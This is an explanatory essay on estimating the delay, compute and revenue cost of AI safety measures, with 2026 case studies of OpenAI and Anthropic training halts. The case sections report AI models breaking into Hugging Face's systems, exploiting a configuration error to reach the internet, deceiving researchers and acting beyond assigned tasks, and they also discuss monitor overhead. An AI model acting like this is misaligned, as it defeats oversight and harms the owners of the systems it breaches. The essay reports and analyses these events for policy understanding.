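# Estimating what an AI safety measure costs in delay, compute and revenue

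## What counts as the cost of a safety measure

A safety measure is anything an AI developer does, or refrains from doing, to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, when it would not otherwise have done so. Examples can include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, training it to refuse certain requests, running a second program to monitor it, and holding back a finished product. Each takes staff time, chips or calendar time, or reduces the model's abilities or sales.

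Researchers call this extra cost the safety tax or the alignment tax. An "aligned" system is one that acts as its developers and users intend. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI risk, defines the tax as the extra cost of making sure a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. This cost includes developer time, compute and lost performance as well as money. The entry also describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system is as good as the unaligned one, so a developer has no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, and the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. Real measures fall somewhere in between, and finding out where requires an estimate.

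### Training and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Later, developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers.

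Training a model and running it for customers, which is called inference, both need compute, the work of specialised chips. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time a customer sends a question. A measure that adds 5% to the compute of a training run therefore costs the same whether the model later has a thousand users or a hundred million. If the measure adds 5% to the compute of inference, its cost grows as customers send more questions.

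### The baseline

The safety tax is the difference between what happens when a developer takes a safety measure and what would have happened otherwise. Economists call the case without the measure the baseline, or the counterfactual. Only one of the two cases ever happens, so estimating the tax always means reconstructing the other.

The estimated cost of a safety measure depends on what the developer would have done without it. Suppose a developer spends eight weeks testing a new model before release, at $2m a week. Compared with no testing, the measure adds eight weeks and $16m. But hardly any company would sell an untested product, and this one might have tested for five weeks anyway because customers complain when software fails. In that case the measure adds three weeks and $6m. If the law already requires six weeks of testing and the company would obey it, the same measure adds only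 two weeks and $4m, a quarter of the first estimate.

Each of these calculations is correct, but they answer different questions. A baseline of no testing measures all the time that testing adds. The usual testing is the right baseline for a manager deciding whether to extend it, and the legal minimum is the right one for anyone who wants to know how much the company does voluntarily. Giving the number without its baseline can mislead readers, because a company that wants to look burdened will prefer the eight-week figure, and a critic who thinks the company does too little will prefer the two-week one.

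Government economists have to estimate the costs of regulations before they exist, and they have written rules for choosing a baseline. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines the baseline in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the proposed rule. It warns that comparing the world with and without a policy is quite different from comparing the world before and after it. In the testing example, suppose the company tested its previous model for only two weeks. A before-and-after comparison gives a delay of six weeks. But the company would have tested the new model for five weeks anyway because it can do more, so the measure caused only three of those six weeks.

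Under the same guidelines, the baseline includes existing legal duties and rules that are certain to take effect later. Analysts normally assume that everyone obeys the existing rules, even where some firms do not, and run a separate analysis if the breaches matter. They use more than one baseline only when no single description of the world without the new rule is reasonable, and they must not then combine results from different baselines. Quoting the eight weeks alongside the $4m would mix two baselines in this way.

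A baseline can also shift over time. If a company adds a week of testing with every model and always measures from its latest practice, each addition looks small and nobody adds up the total. Regulators face a similar problem when a rule largely restates what a statute already requires, because a baseline that includes the statute makes the rule's cost look close to zero. For such rules, the US government's 2003 guidance to its agencies recommends a baseline from before the statute (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). If an agency can separate out the parts of the rule where it had a choice, it may measure their cost against a baseline that includes the statute.

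### Delay, compute, capability and revenue

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). The performance tax is how much worse the aligned model does at some task than an unaligned one would. The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who rate its answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

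Two years earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had drawn similar distinctions in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts. He calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if its makers can create it no later, or not much later. Kokotajlo compares a system with its rivals, whereas Leike compares it with the same developer's model without the alignment work. These comparisons can give different results. A company with a six-month lead can lose two months to a safety measure and still be first, even though the delay counts as a tax in Leike's sense. A company that is level with its rival may fall behind after a delay of two weeks.

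How much each kind of cost matters also depends on the type of competition. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first AI system to pass some threshold improves so fast that its owner gains control of the future. In that world, a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build than a rival's, even if the system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI instead spread through the economy over decades, the 100 days would matter little, and price and quality would determine which project succeeded.

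The two schemes map onto the quantities that people try to estimate as follows.

| What the developer loses | Leike's tax | Kokotajlo's competitiveness | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time to deployment | Date | Days or weeks |
| Compute | Development, for training and testing; performance, where extra inference makes up for a weaker model | Cost | Chip-hours or dollars |
| Capability | Performance | Performance | Points on a test |
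| Revenue | No separate tax; it follows from the others | No separate kind; it follows from the others | Dollars |

Loss of capability has received most of the formal attention, but definitions of it use different baselines. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus the same model's score after safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) also compares an aligned model with its unaligned counterpart, but only on harmless requests, where a helpful answer is both safe and expected. It leaves out measures such as filtering harmful material from the training data.

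A subtraction of this kind isolates the cost of safety only if the two models differ in nothing else, and often they do. The late stage of training also makes a pretrained model, which only continues text, more helpful. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model with this training, to those of the raw GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The tax on usefulness was therefore heavily negative relative to the raw model, but it might have been positive relative to a model with the same helpfulness training and no safety content. Leike adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which could carry a tax of their own.

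A rival's product is an even worse baseline. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2, an image generator, with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted. Leike cites this case but acknowledges that it is only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

Measuring all of these costs in one unit would be convenient. Leike proposes measuring lost performance by the extra compute needed to make up for it. If a more aligned model needs T% more compute at inference to match the old level of performance, the tax is T%. If the developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. For a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives 40%, but by the counting in the previous example the figure should be 30%, because the baseline already includes one of the four answers.

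Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests speed as the common unit. Speed here means how fast a developer moves toward its goals compared with a developer that ignores the risk of its own AI causing harm. The cost of a safety measure might then equal a 20% slowdown of all the company's staff and compute. If that means working at 80% of the former speed, a 100-day project takes 125 days. This unit suits a research programme better than a business, because converting a lost customer into days requires an assumption about what the money would have paid for.

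### One-off and recurring, average and marginal

Some costs arise once. Leike made a rough guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and thought most of this did not depend on model size, so improving a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. Going from the pretrained GPT-3 to an aligned model took about nine months at first, but about three by the time Leike wrote, with data and code to reuse. An estimate from the first use of a technique will therefore overstate the cost of later uses. However, Leike argues that more capable models will at some point need different techniques, and a developer will then have to pay for development again.

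Recurring costs, such as running a monitor on every answer, continue as long as the product is on sale. For these, the difference between average and marginal cost matters most. The average cost is the total divided by everything the system does, while the marginal cost is that of one more unit, such as one more checked action or one more week of tests. In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?*, Ozzie Gooen (2026), who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this difference to answer the common objection that any company that pays for expensive safety will lose to one that does not. A developer could treat only the most dangerous 0.1% of its AI's actions at 100 times the normal cost, and its total bill would rise by roughly 10%. The argument depends on finding those actions. Gooen suggests designing the work so that the critical steps sit in a few places, much as a company gives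 only a few employees access to its bank account. A developer that cannot do this has to treat far more actions, and treating 1% of them would about double the bill.

The marginal cost is also the relevant one when deciding whether to add more safety. In Redwood's model, a developer ranks possible measures by how much safety each adds for its cost, then adopts them in that order until it reaches the limit of what it will give up. A testing programme can add a lot of safety for its cost on average while its last two weeks add little for theirs, or the reverse.

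When a cost is given as a percentage, its size depends on what it is a percentage of. Leike imagines using AI to do alignment research that would cost 1% as much as developing the next system. A 1,000% tax on that research would raise its cost to only 11% of the cost of developing the system.

### Who bears the cost

The gross cost of a safety measure is what the developer loses because of it. The net cost is the gross cost minus the gains from the same measure, such as sales to customers who buy because the product is safer. Net cost can be negative.

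Cost to the developer also differs from cost to society. EPA's guidelines call the money a regulated firm spends on obeying a rule its compliance cost. Social cost is the sum of all opportunity costs that the rule causes, where an opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same resources. It includes the goods that people no longer buy because the price has risen, but leaves out transfers, which move money from one party to another without using anything up. If a delayed launch sends $10m of orders to a rival, the developer loses $10m of revenue, but the rival gains it and the customers still have a product. From those lost orders, society loses only whatever made the delayed model better or cheaper than the substitute. Chips that stood idle during the delay are a loss to both the developer and society, because somebody could have used them.

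A company deciding for itself whether to adopt a safety measure will look at its own cost, but a legislator should look at the cost to society as a whole, and has reason to ask which of the two a company's figure measures.

### A tax that changes with capability

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about AI strategy, treats the tax on a given system as a curve rather than the fixed amount assumed so far. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) plots the investment in safety that a technology needs against the investment already made in its capabilities. For some problems the curve flattens out. Once engineers know how to build with fire-resistant materials, for example, they can keep doing so at little extra cost, even in much larger buildings. For others, such as computer security, the curve keeps rising, because every advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack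 them. Most cases mix the two, and Cotton-Barratt expects a typical curve to climb to a peak while people are still learning how to make the technology safe, then settle at a lower level that lasts.

Cotton-Barratt defines the safety tax as safety investment divided by capability investment, and he thinks its peak matters most for whether developers can be brought to invest that much in safety. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to coordinate, while one that reaches 1,000 times the capability investment would take very serious coordination. So a cost measured on this year's models is weak evidence about the next generation's, especially if the measurement falls before the peak. He acknowledges in a footnote that the tax curve combines upfront research with the cost of applying it, so its shape depends on how much of each a developer does.

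A theoretical argument by Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, points the other way for part of the tax. Young complains that researchers use the term informally, usually for a difference in test scores, and offers a definition. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) represents a model's internal state as a point in a high-dimensional space. Safety is a direction in that space, and the model's abilities span a region of it. The tax rate, τ, is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto that region, and runs from 0 to 1. If training can move the internal state by at most a distance B, the most safety a developer can gain while leaving every ability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). This maximum is B at τ = 0, 0.8B at τ = 0.36, and zero at τ = 1.

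Young then splits τ into two parts. One comes from real overlap between safety and ability in the data, and scaling does not remove it. The other arises because a model must fit many features into limited space. This part roughly halves when the number of dimensions doubles if the number of abilities stays the same, but it does not shrink if abilities multiply as fast as dimensions. Young derives this result mathematically, assuming that models store concepts as directions, and offers no measurements for it. The result covers only lost ability, whereas Cotton-Barratt's curve covers all the work of making a technology safe, so both could be right.

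### An invented developer

To show how the separate costs relate, the example below works out those costs for one fictional developer, using made-up numbers.

The company sells $150m of AI services a day, or about $55bn a year, in a market where customers could spend $450m a day. It spends $30bn a year on compute, or about $82m a day. Inference (serving customers) takes 45% of that, or $13.5bn. Capability research, including training new models, takes 50%, or $15bn. Safety research takes the remaining 5%, or $1.5bn.

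The company is considering a safety measure with three parts. It would run a monitor on its tool-using models (those that can operate other software as well as write text), halt late-stage training for two weeks, and accept a slightly lower test score in the model it releases. In the baseline, the company does none of these things.

The monitor is a recurring compute cost that grows with use. The halt is a one-time cost in time and in the work the company's chips would have done. The lower score has no upfront cost but may reduce sales for as long as the model is on the market.

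The cost of the measure does not include the $1.5bn spent on safety research. The company would spend that money with or without the measure, so it cancels out when one case is subtracted from the other. This holds even though the company could report the $1.5bn as a "safety tax" of 5% of its compute, or 10% of its spending on capability research.

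## Delay: comparing the launch date with the one that would have been

The invented company plans to halt late-stage training for two weeks, but its managers do not know how much later customers will get the model as a result. The launch delay is the number of days between the actual launch date and the date on which the company would have launched without the measure. The actual date is public after launch, and there are four main ways to estimate the other one.

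### Four ways to estimate the missing date

The simplest way to estimate the delay is to compare the launch date with the developer's own earlier target. If a company planned to launch on 1 May, took a safety measure and launched on 1 June, the estimated delay is 31 days. This is right only if the company would otherwise have met its target, and software projects often run late for ordinary reasons. If the company missed its last three targets by an average of 20 days, it would probably have missed this one too. If it would have been 20 days late again, the measure accounts for only 11 of the 31 days. A target is much better evidence if the company wrote it down before taking the measure, because a company that names its target afterwards can pick a date that makes the delay look longer.

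An outsider who doesn't know the target can look at how long the developer's previous models took to go from the end of training to release. Suppose they took 100 days on average and the new model took 160. The estimated delay is 60 days, assuming the new model needed about as much ordinary work as the old ones. That assumption can be badly wrong. According to Leike, OpenAI's alignment work after pretraining shrank from about nine months to three, so using nine months as the baseline would suggest that the later safety work had saved half a year. The earlier models also had safety work, so this method measures only the time that a developer adds to its previous practice.

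Another possible baseline is the release date of a sister product that skipped the measure. If a company builds two models side by side and gives only one of them an extra month of testing, the other's release date suggests when the tested model would have been ready without it. This works only if the two models are equally close to completion. Usually they are not, because the company exempts the sister product for being smaller and less capable, and smaller models tend to be quicker to finish. The comparison then overestimates the delay.

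The last method compares release dates in regions with different rules. Google opened Bard, its chatbot, to users in the US and the UK on 21 March 2023 and to users in the EU on 13 July, 114 days later. Google had planned an earlier EU launch but postponed it in June, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, said that Google had not given it enough information. EU rules don't explain all 114 days, though, because Google opened Bard to most other countries only on 10 May, 64 days before the EU.

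A second example is Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI released it in the US and many other countries on 9 December 2024, and in the EU on 28 February 2025, 81 days later. The UK, which is outside the EU and has no equivalent of its AI Act, got Sora on the same day as the EU, so the AI Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A gap between regional launch dates measures the effect of the rules only if the company would otherwise have launched everywhere at once. Companies also stagger launches because they are short of chips, have to translate the product, or care more about their home market. Even where rules do cause the gap, they may be privacy or competition rules rather than AI safety rules. The method also misses any delay that the rules cause everywhere, such as when a company holds a model back worldwide until it complies with EU rules.

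### The critical path

Some of the tasks in launching a model can run at the same time. The longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, which project managers call the critical path, determines the launch date. A task outside that chain can run late by a certain number of days, called its slack, without affecting the launch. Safety work therefore delays a launch only if nothing else would have held it up as long.

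Suppose the invented company has to finish late-stage training, test the model for 20 days, and then launch. It also has to stop training for 6 days to replace faulty network equipment in its data centre. Without the safety measure, training would end on 10 March and the model would launch on 30 March. The safety measure halts training for 14 days, and the engineers replace the equipment during the halt. Training then ends on 18 March, and the model launches on 7 April. The launch is delayed by 8 days rather than 14 because the company would have had to stop training for 6 days anyway.

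The same halt can cause a longer or shorter delay, depending on what else the launch was waiting for.

| What else held up the launch | Launch without the halt | Launch with the halt | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 March | 7 April | 14 days |
| 6 days of equipment work | 30 March | 7 April | 8 days |
| The equipment work, and a data centre for serving customers that opens on 4 April | 4 April | 7 April | 3 days |
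| The equipment work, and a data centre that opens on 10 April | 10 April | 10 April | None |

Even in the last case the halt costs something, because the company pays for its chips whether or not they are training a model.

The 6 days can be subtracted from the delay only if the company would have had to stop training for the equipment work before the launch anyway. If the old equipment could have lasted until after the launch, and the engineers replaced it early because the halt gave them the chance, the halt delayed the launch by the full 14 days. The early replacement still has some value, which lowers the overall cost of the measure but doesn't shorten the delay.

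Some measures delay the next model instead of the current one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article very critical of the company, describes the rule and notes that it exempts safety research. Such a rule need not delay the sale of the new model. Its effect on the following one depends on how much more slowly the researchers work with the old model during those two weeks. If the new model would let them work 10% faster, they could do 14 days of work in about 12.7 days, so the rule sets them back by about 1.3 days.

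### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. The company said that it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. That is how long the work took, and the delay it caused was probably shorter, because some of the work was necessary for any product. The late training that makes a model safer also makes it useful enough to sell. OpenAI also had to prepare to serve the model to many people, which it could do at the same time.

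Comparing GPT-4 with earlier models gives a smaller estimate. If the usual time from pretrained to aligned model was Leike's three months, GPT-4 took about four months longer. This estimate is also uncertain, because GPT-4 was more capable and may have needed more work of every kind, and because the three months already included alignment.

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, and confirmed in March that it had been running on GPT-4. So at least some people were using GPT-4 five weeks before OpenAI released it. But Bing had its own safeguards, and Microsoft at first let in only a limited number of people, so we can't tell from its launch date when OpenAI would have been ready for a full release. The three methods give delays of five weeks, four months and six months for the same launch, and there is too little public information to choose between them.

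Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed the release of the first Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. His claim is about the release date, so it comes closer to measuring the delay than OpenAI's six months of work does, but it still depends on his account of when Anthropic would otherwise have released the model.

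### OpenAI's halt in August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that can use software to carry out tasks on its own. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how many days any launch had moved.

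The launch delay could be much shorter than two weeks. Other research, work on customer products and smaller training runs continued during the halt, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release a new model soon and that the halt would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

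OpenAI released the new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the two-week halt covered some of Astra's training, and that the company had delayed parts of Astra's "development and release" while it strengthened its safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark unless most of Astra's delay came from something other than the training halt.

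On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety rules. It promised more testing and stricter security before any release. A White House official told reporters that the company had informed the government of its plans to delay the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

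The decisions of 7 August delayed Astra's 3 September launch by at most 27 days. The delay would be the full 27 days if Astra was ready to launch on 7 August, but 13 days if it still needed two weeks of ordinary testing. Any delay from before 7 August would be additional. Narrowing this estimate would require knowing OpenAI's earlier target date, but Axios reported at the time that the release date was unclear.

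The estimated delay again depends on the baseline. Axios noted that OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow down. The whole delay can be attributed to safety if the baseline is a developer with no such framework, but there is no added delay if the baseline is OpenAI's usual practice of following its own rules, because the company would have slowed down anyway.

OpenAI held back its largest run for longer than two weeks and restarted it on 28 August, but that run was for future versions of Astra, so it could not have delayed the launch on 3 September. Any effect would appear in a later launch. Before then, OpenAI halted its training again after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement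 learning training and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped.

OpenAI has resumed training, but it now trains its most capable models without internet access and intends to do so until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A restriction like this can slow development for months after a halt has ended, so counting only the days of the halt would leave out any such slowdown.

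### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but dropped that plan at the end of September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

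An earlier target date is known in this case, but only to the month. Customers waited 47 days longer for an improved Astra if OpenAI would have launched on 1 October, and 17 days longer if it would have launched on 31 October.

The effect of those days on OpenAI depends on how the two versions are related. GPT-6.2 Astra may be a repaired version of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company would otherwise have sold in October. In that case the sequence of models is behind schedule, and the next one will probably be late too. If OpenAI had instead always planned to release GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, it lost one intermediate product for 17 to 47 days, and the sequence was back on schedule by 17 November.

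OpenAI's cheaper model, Sol, looks like a useful comparison. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, a Turkish news report, OpenAI upgraded Sol to version 6.1 at its DevDay event, a few weeks after the first Astra came out, and then released version 6.2 of both models together. Version 6.1 was the only step Astra missed, which fits with the idea that both models would have reached it in the autumn. But nothing suggests that OpenAI skipped Sol's safety tests. Sol may have passed them, and a cheaper model for everyday coding and writing may also have been easier to finish.

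It is also debatable how much of this delay was due to safety. In the statement Bloomberg quoted, OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users about the work it had done. These are safety problems but also product defects, since a business that gives a program access to its files doesn't want it to do things nobody asked for. A developer that cared only about sales might also have held the model back, perhaps for a shorter time, and the safety measure caused only the difference between the two delays. The range of 17 to 47 days is therefore an upper estimate.

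### Anthropic's delay to pre-training

Anthropic has also delayed its own training twice in 2026. In the summer it paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026) reported the pause on 2 September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

The second delay became public on 26 October, in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. The company said it had delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Anthropic warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

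On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of pre-training by at least six weeks, "from November to January", to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (Amodei, 2026; passage reposted on LessWrong by StanislavKrym, 2026). He wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

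A delay from November to January could last anywhere from 32 days (November 30 to January 1) to 91 days (November 1 to January 31), and "at least six weeks" raises the minimum to 42 days. The delay could also grow, because Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. As of early December 2026, the planned start is still in the future, so six weeks is a forecast.

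Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Suppose this research leads to improvements that the company would not have found otherwise and that shorten the later training by 10 days. A gross delay of 42 days then becomes a net delay of 32 days.

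Other changes could make the final delay longer. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The later stages of training may also take longer with fewer people working on them. But better alignment early on might save time in the tests before release. Pre-training is only the first step, so the effect on the launch date won't be clear until the later steps are done.

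The delay has certainly not affected the products that Anthropic has sold so far. Tech Trenches points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which shows that Anthropic has not stopped selling new models. But these releases are little help in estimating the cost of the delay, since none of the three models could have come from a pre-training run that was due to start in November.

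Delays are easier to measure when the model is already finished. In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. If the model was otherwise ready to sell in February, the whole hold counts as delay. Because he gave only the months, the delay could be anywhere from 93 to 149 days.

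### Telling a safety pause from a failing training run

Training runs sometimes go badly for technical reasons, such as a model that stops improving or a data fault that spoils weeks of work. A company in that position would rather announce that it had paused for safety. 刘 reports that Chinese internet users raised this suspicion about OpenAI in August, and wondered whether safety would become the standard excuse for a disappointing run. Archimedes, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, had a milder version of the same doubt about Anthropic, suggesting that the company had perhaps just finished pre-training some models and would spend the next weeks on the later stages of training, as in any normal cycle.

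Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts.

Both explanations can be true at once. The delay caused by the measure depends on what the company would have done without it, not on which motive was stronger. Suppose a developer halts a run for 14 days for safety reasons, but the run had become unstable and engineers would have had to stop it for 9 days anyway to repair it. The safety measure then delayed training by 5 days.

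The best evidence would be a schedule the company wrote before it decided on the delay, such as a training plan or a contract reserving chips for particular dates. Anthropic's prospectus is a partial substitute. The company filed it on 26 October, before pre-training was due to start in November, so it cannot have invented the delay to cover up a run that began that month and failed. False statements in a prospectus also carry legal risk, which is why even the sceptical Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. But the filing doesn't show that the data and the model's design would have been ready in November.

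How much the company stopped also helps show why it stopped. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. Bad results in one training run are a reason to stop that run, but they would not explain such a broad halt, so the safety explanation is much more plausible here. This argument is weaker for the largest run, which stayed on hold longer than the rest.

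Safety work sometimes leaves traces that outsiders can check. During its September halt, OpenAI used AI agents to attack its own research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software. The company says it reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, according to The Tribune. The maintainers know whether and when they received the reports. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but these were in its own internal systems, so outsiders have no similar way to confirm the number. Such traces can show that the company did safety work during the halt, but not that training would otherwise have continued.

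The training records could come closer to showing that. They contain the model's test scores up to the halt and the settings the company used when it restarted. If the scores were rising as expected and training resumed from the same saved copy of the model with the same settings, the run was probably healthy. If the engineers went back to a much older copy and changed the data, it was probably in trouble. These signs are not conclusive, because a safety measure can also change the training, as when OpenAI resumed without internet access. A reviewer would want to see the reasons the engineers wrote down at the time.

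A restart condition that the company sets in advance would also be useful, especially if someone else can check when it is met. Without one, a halt that began for safety reasons can continue for other reasons without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic alone decides whether its security is good enough to begin pre-training in January.

Outside evaluators working inside the companies could in principle examine all of this. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to study how fast AI progress was accelerating, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that companies are not giving such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Training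 records are among the things a company would most want to keep secret.

Employees already have that access. Another commenter on LessWrong, Jacob Young, expects that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using a false pause as cover. That is a reason to believe the company did postpone its pre-training. It is weaker evidence about the length of the delay, because an employee may know that the plan changed without knowing when the model would otherwise have been ready.

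## Compute: counting the chips a safety measure uses or leaves idle

A safety measure can tie up a lot of compute without delaying a launch. The invented company's halt does this when the launch is already waiting for a new data centre.

The basic unit of compute is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. The dollar cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price per chip-hour. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, as 2.53 H100s. It also estimates that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 for an H100-equivalent hour in 2024. At $2 an hour, the invented company's $30bn a year pays for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running continuously.

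### Where the compute goes

Most of the compute cost of a safety measure falls into one of five places, each with its own formula.

| Where the compute goes | Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Extra chip-hours of training × price | Larger models, and more of them |
| Safety evaluations | Tests × attempts at each test × versions of the model × chip-hours per attempt × price | More versions, longer tasks |
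| Monitors at inference | Overhead rate × cost of the inference that the monitor watches | Customer use |
| Safety research | Chip-hours beyond what the developer would have spent anyway × price | The research budget |
| Idle capacity during a halt | Halted chips × hours × share not put to other work × price | The length of the halt |

Extra training is the simplest case. If safety training lengthens a $400m run by 3%, it costs $12m for that model.

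Evaluations repeat each test because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 tests ten times each on four versions of a model, using half a chip-hour per attempt. That takes 40,000 chip-hours, or $80,000 at $2 an hour. Tests in which an agent works for a long time use more chip-hours per attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release, describes a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. OpenAI gave no compute figure, but even at two chip-hours per task the simulation would have cost only about $216,000 for each model tested. For most evaluations, staff time and calendar time probably matter more than chips.

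The research formula counts only what the developer adds, so the invented company's existing $1.5bn of safety research stays out of it.

### The denominator

The best-known published figure for monitoring comes from OpenAI, which in August 2026 put the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and added that it varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. To convert that percentage into an amount of compute, we need to know how much inference the monitor covers.

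Suppose the invented company's tool-using models take $7.5bn of inference compute a year, a quarter of its $30bn total. A monitor with an overhead of 20% costs $1.5bn a year, which is 5% of the total. The same $1.5bn is also about 11% of the company's compute for serving customers and 2.7% of its revenue. All four percentages describe one bill. (The bill happens to equal the company's existing safety research budget, but the two are separate.)

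Some press reports misstated what the 20% was a percentage of. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly reported that the 20% was relative to the monitored workloads, but its next sentence described this as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". Even if OpenAI monitored all the work on the cluster, the monitor would take only a sixth of the cluster, because 20 units of monitoring on top of 100 units of work make 120. Xataka's Spanish report, *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, has a headline about companies spending 20% of their resources on alignment, although the article itself explains that OpenAI did not mean this. The figure is also easily confused with the 20% of its compute that OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023.

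The word "inference" can also be misleading. It usually refers to answering customers, but a model in reinforcement learning training also does inference when it generates attempts at a task. Scoring those attempts and adjusting the model's weights take additional compute. A 20% monitoring overhead on inference therefore adds less than 20% to the run's total compute. If generating attempts takes 70% of that compute, monitoring adds 14%.

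Even the total depends on which chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that Epoch AI thinks could amount to as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. It is debatable whether those chips count as OpenAI's compute. If the invented company had a similar partner, including the partner's chips would raise the total from $30bn to $37.5bn and lower the monitor's share from 5% to 4%.

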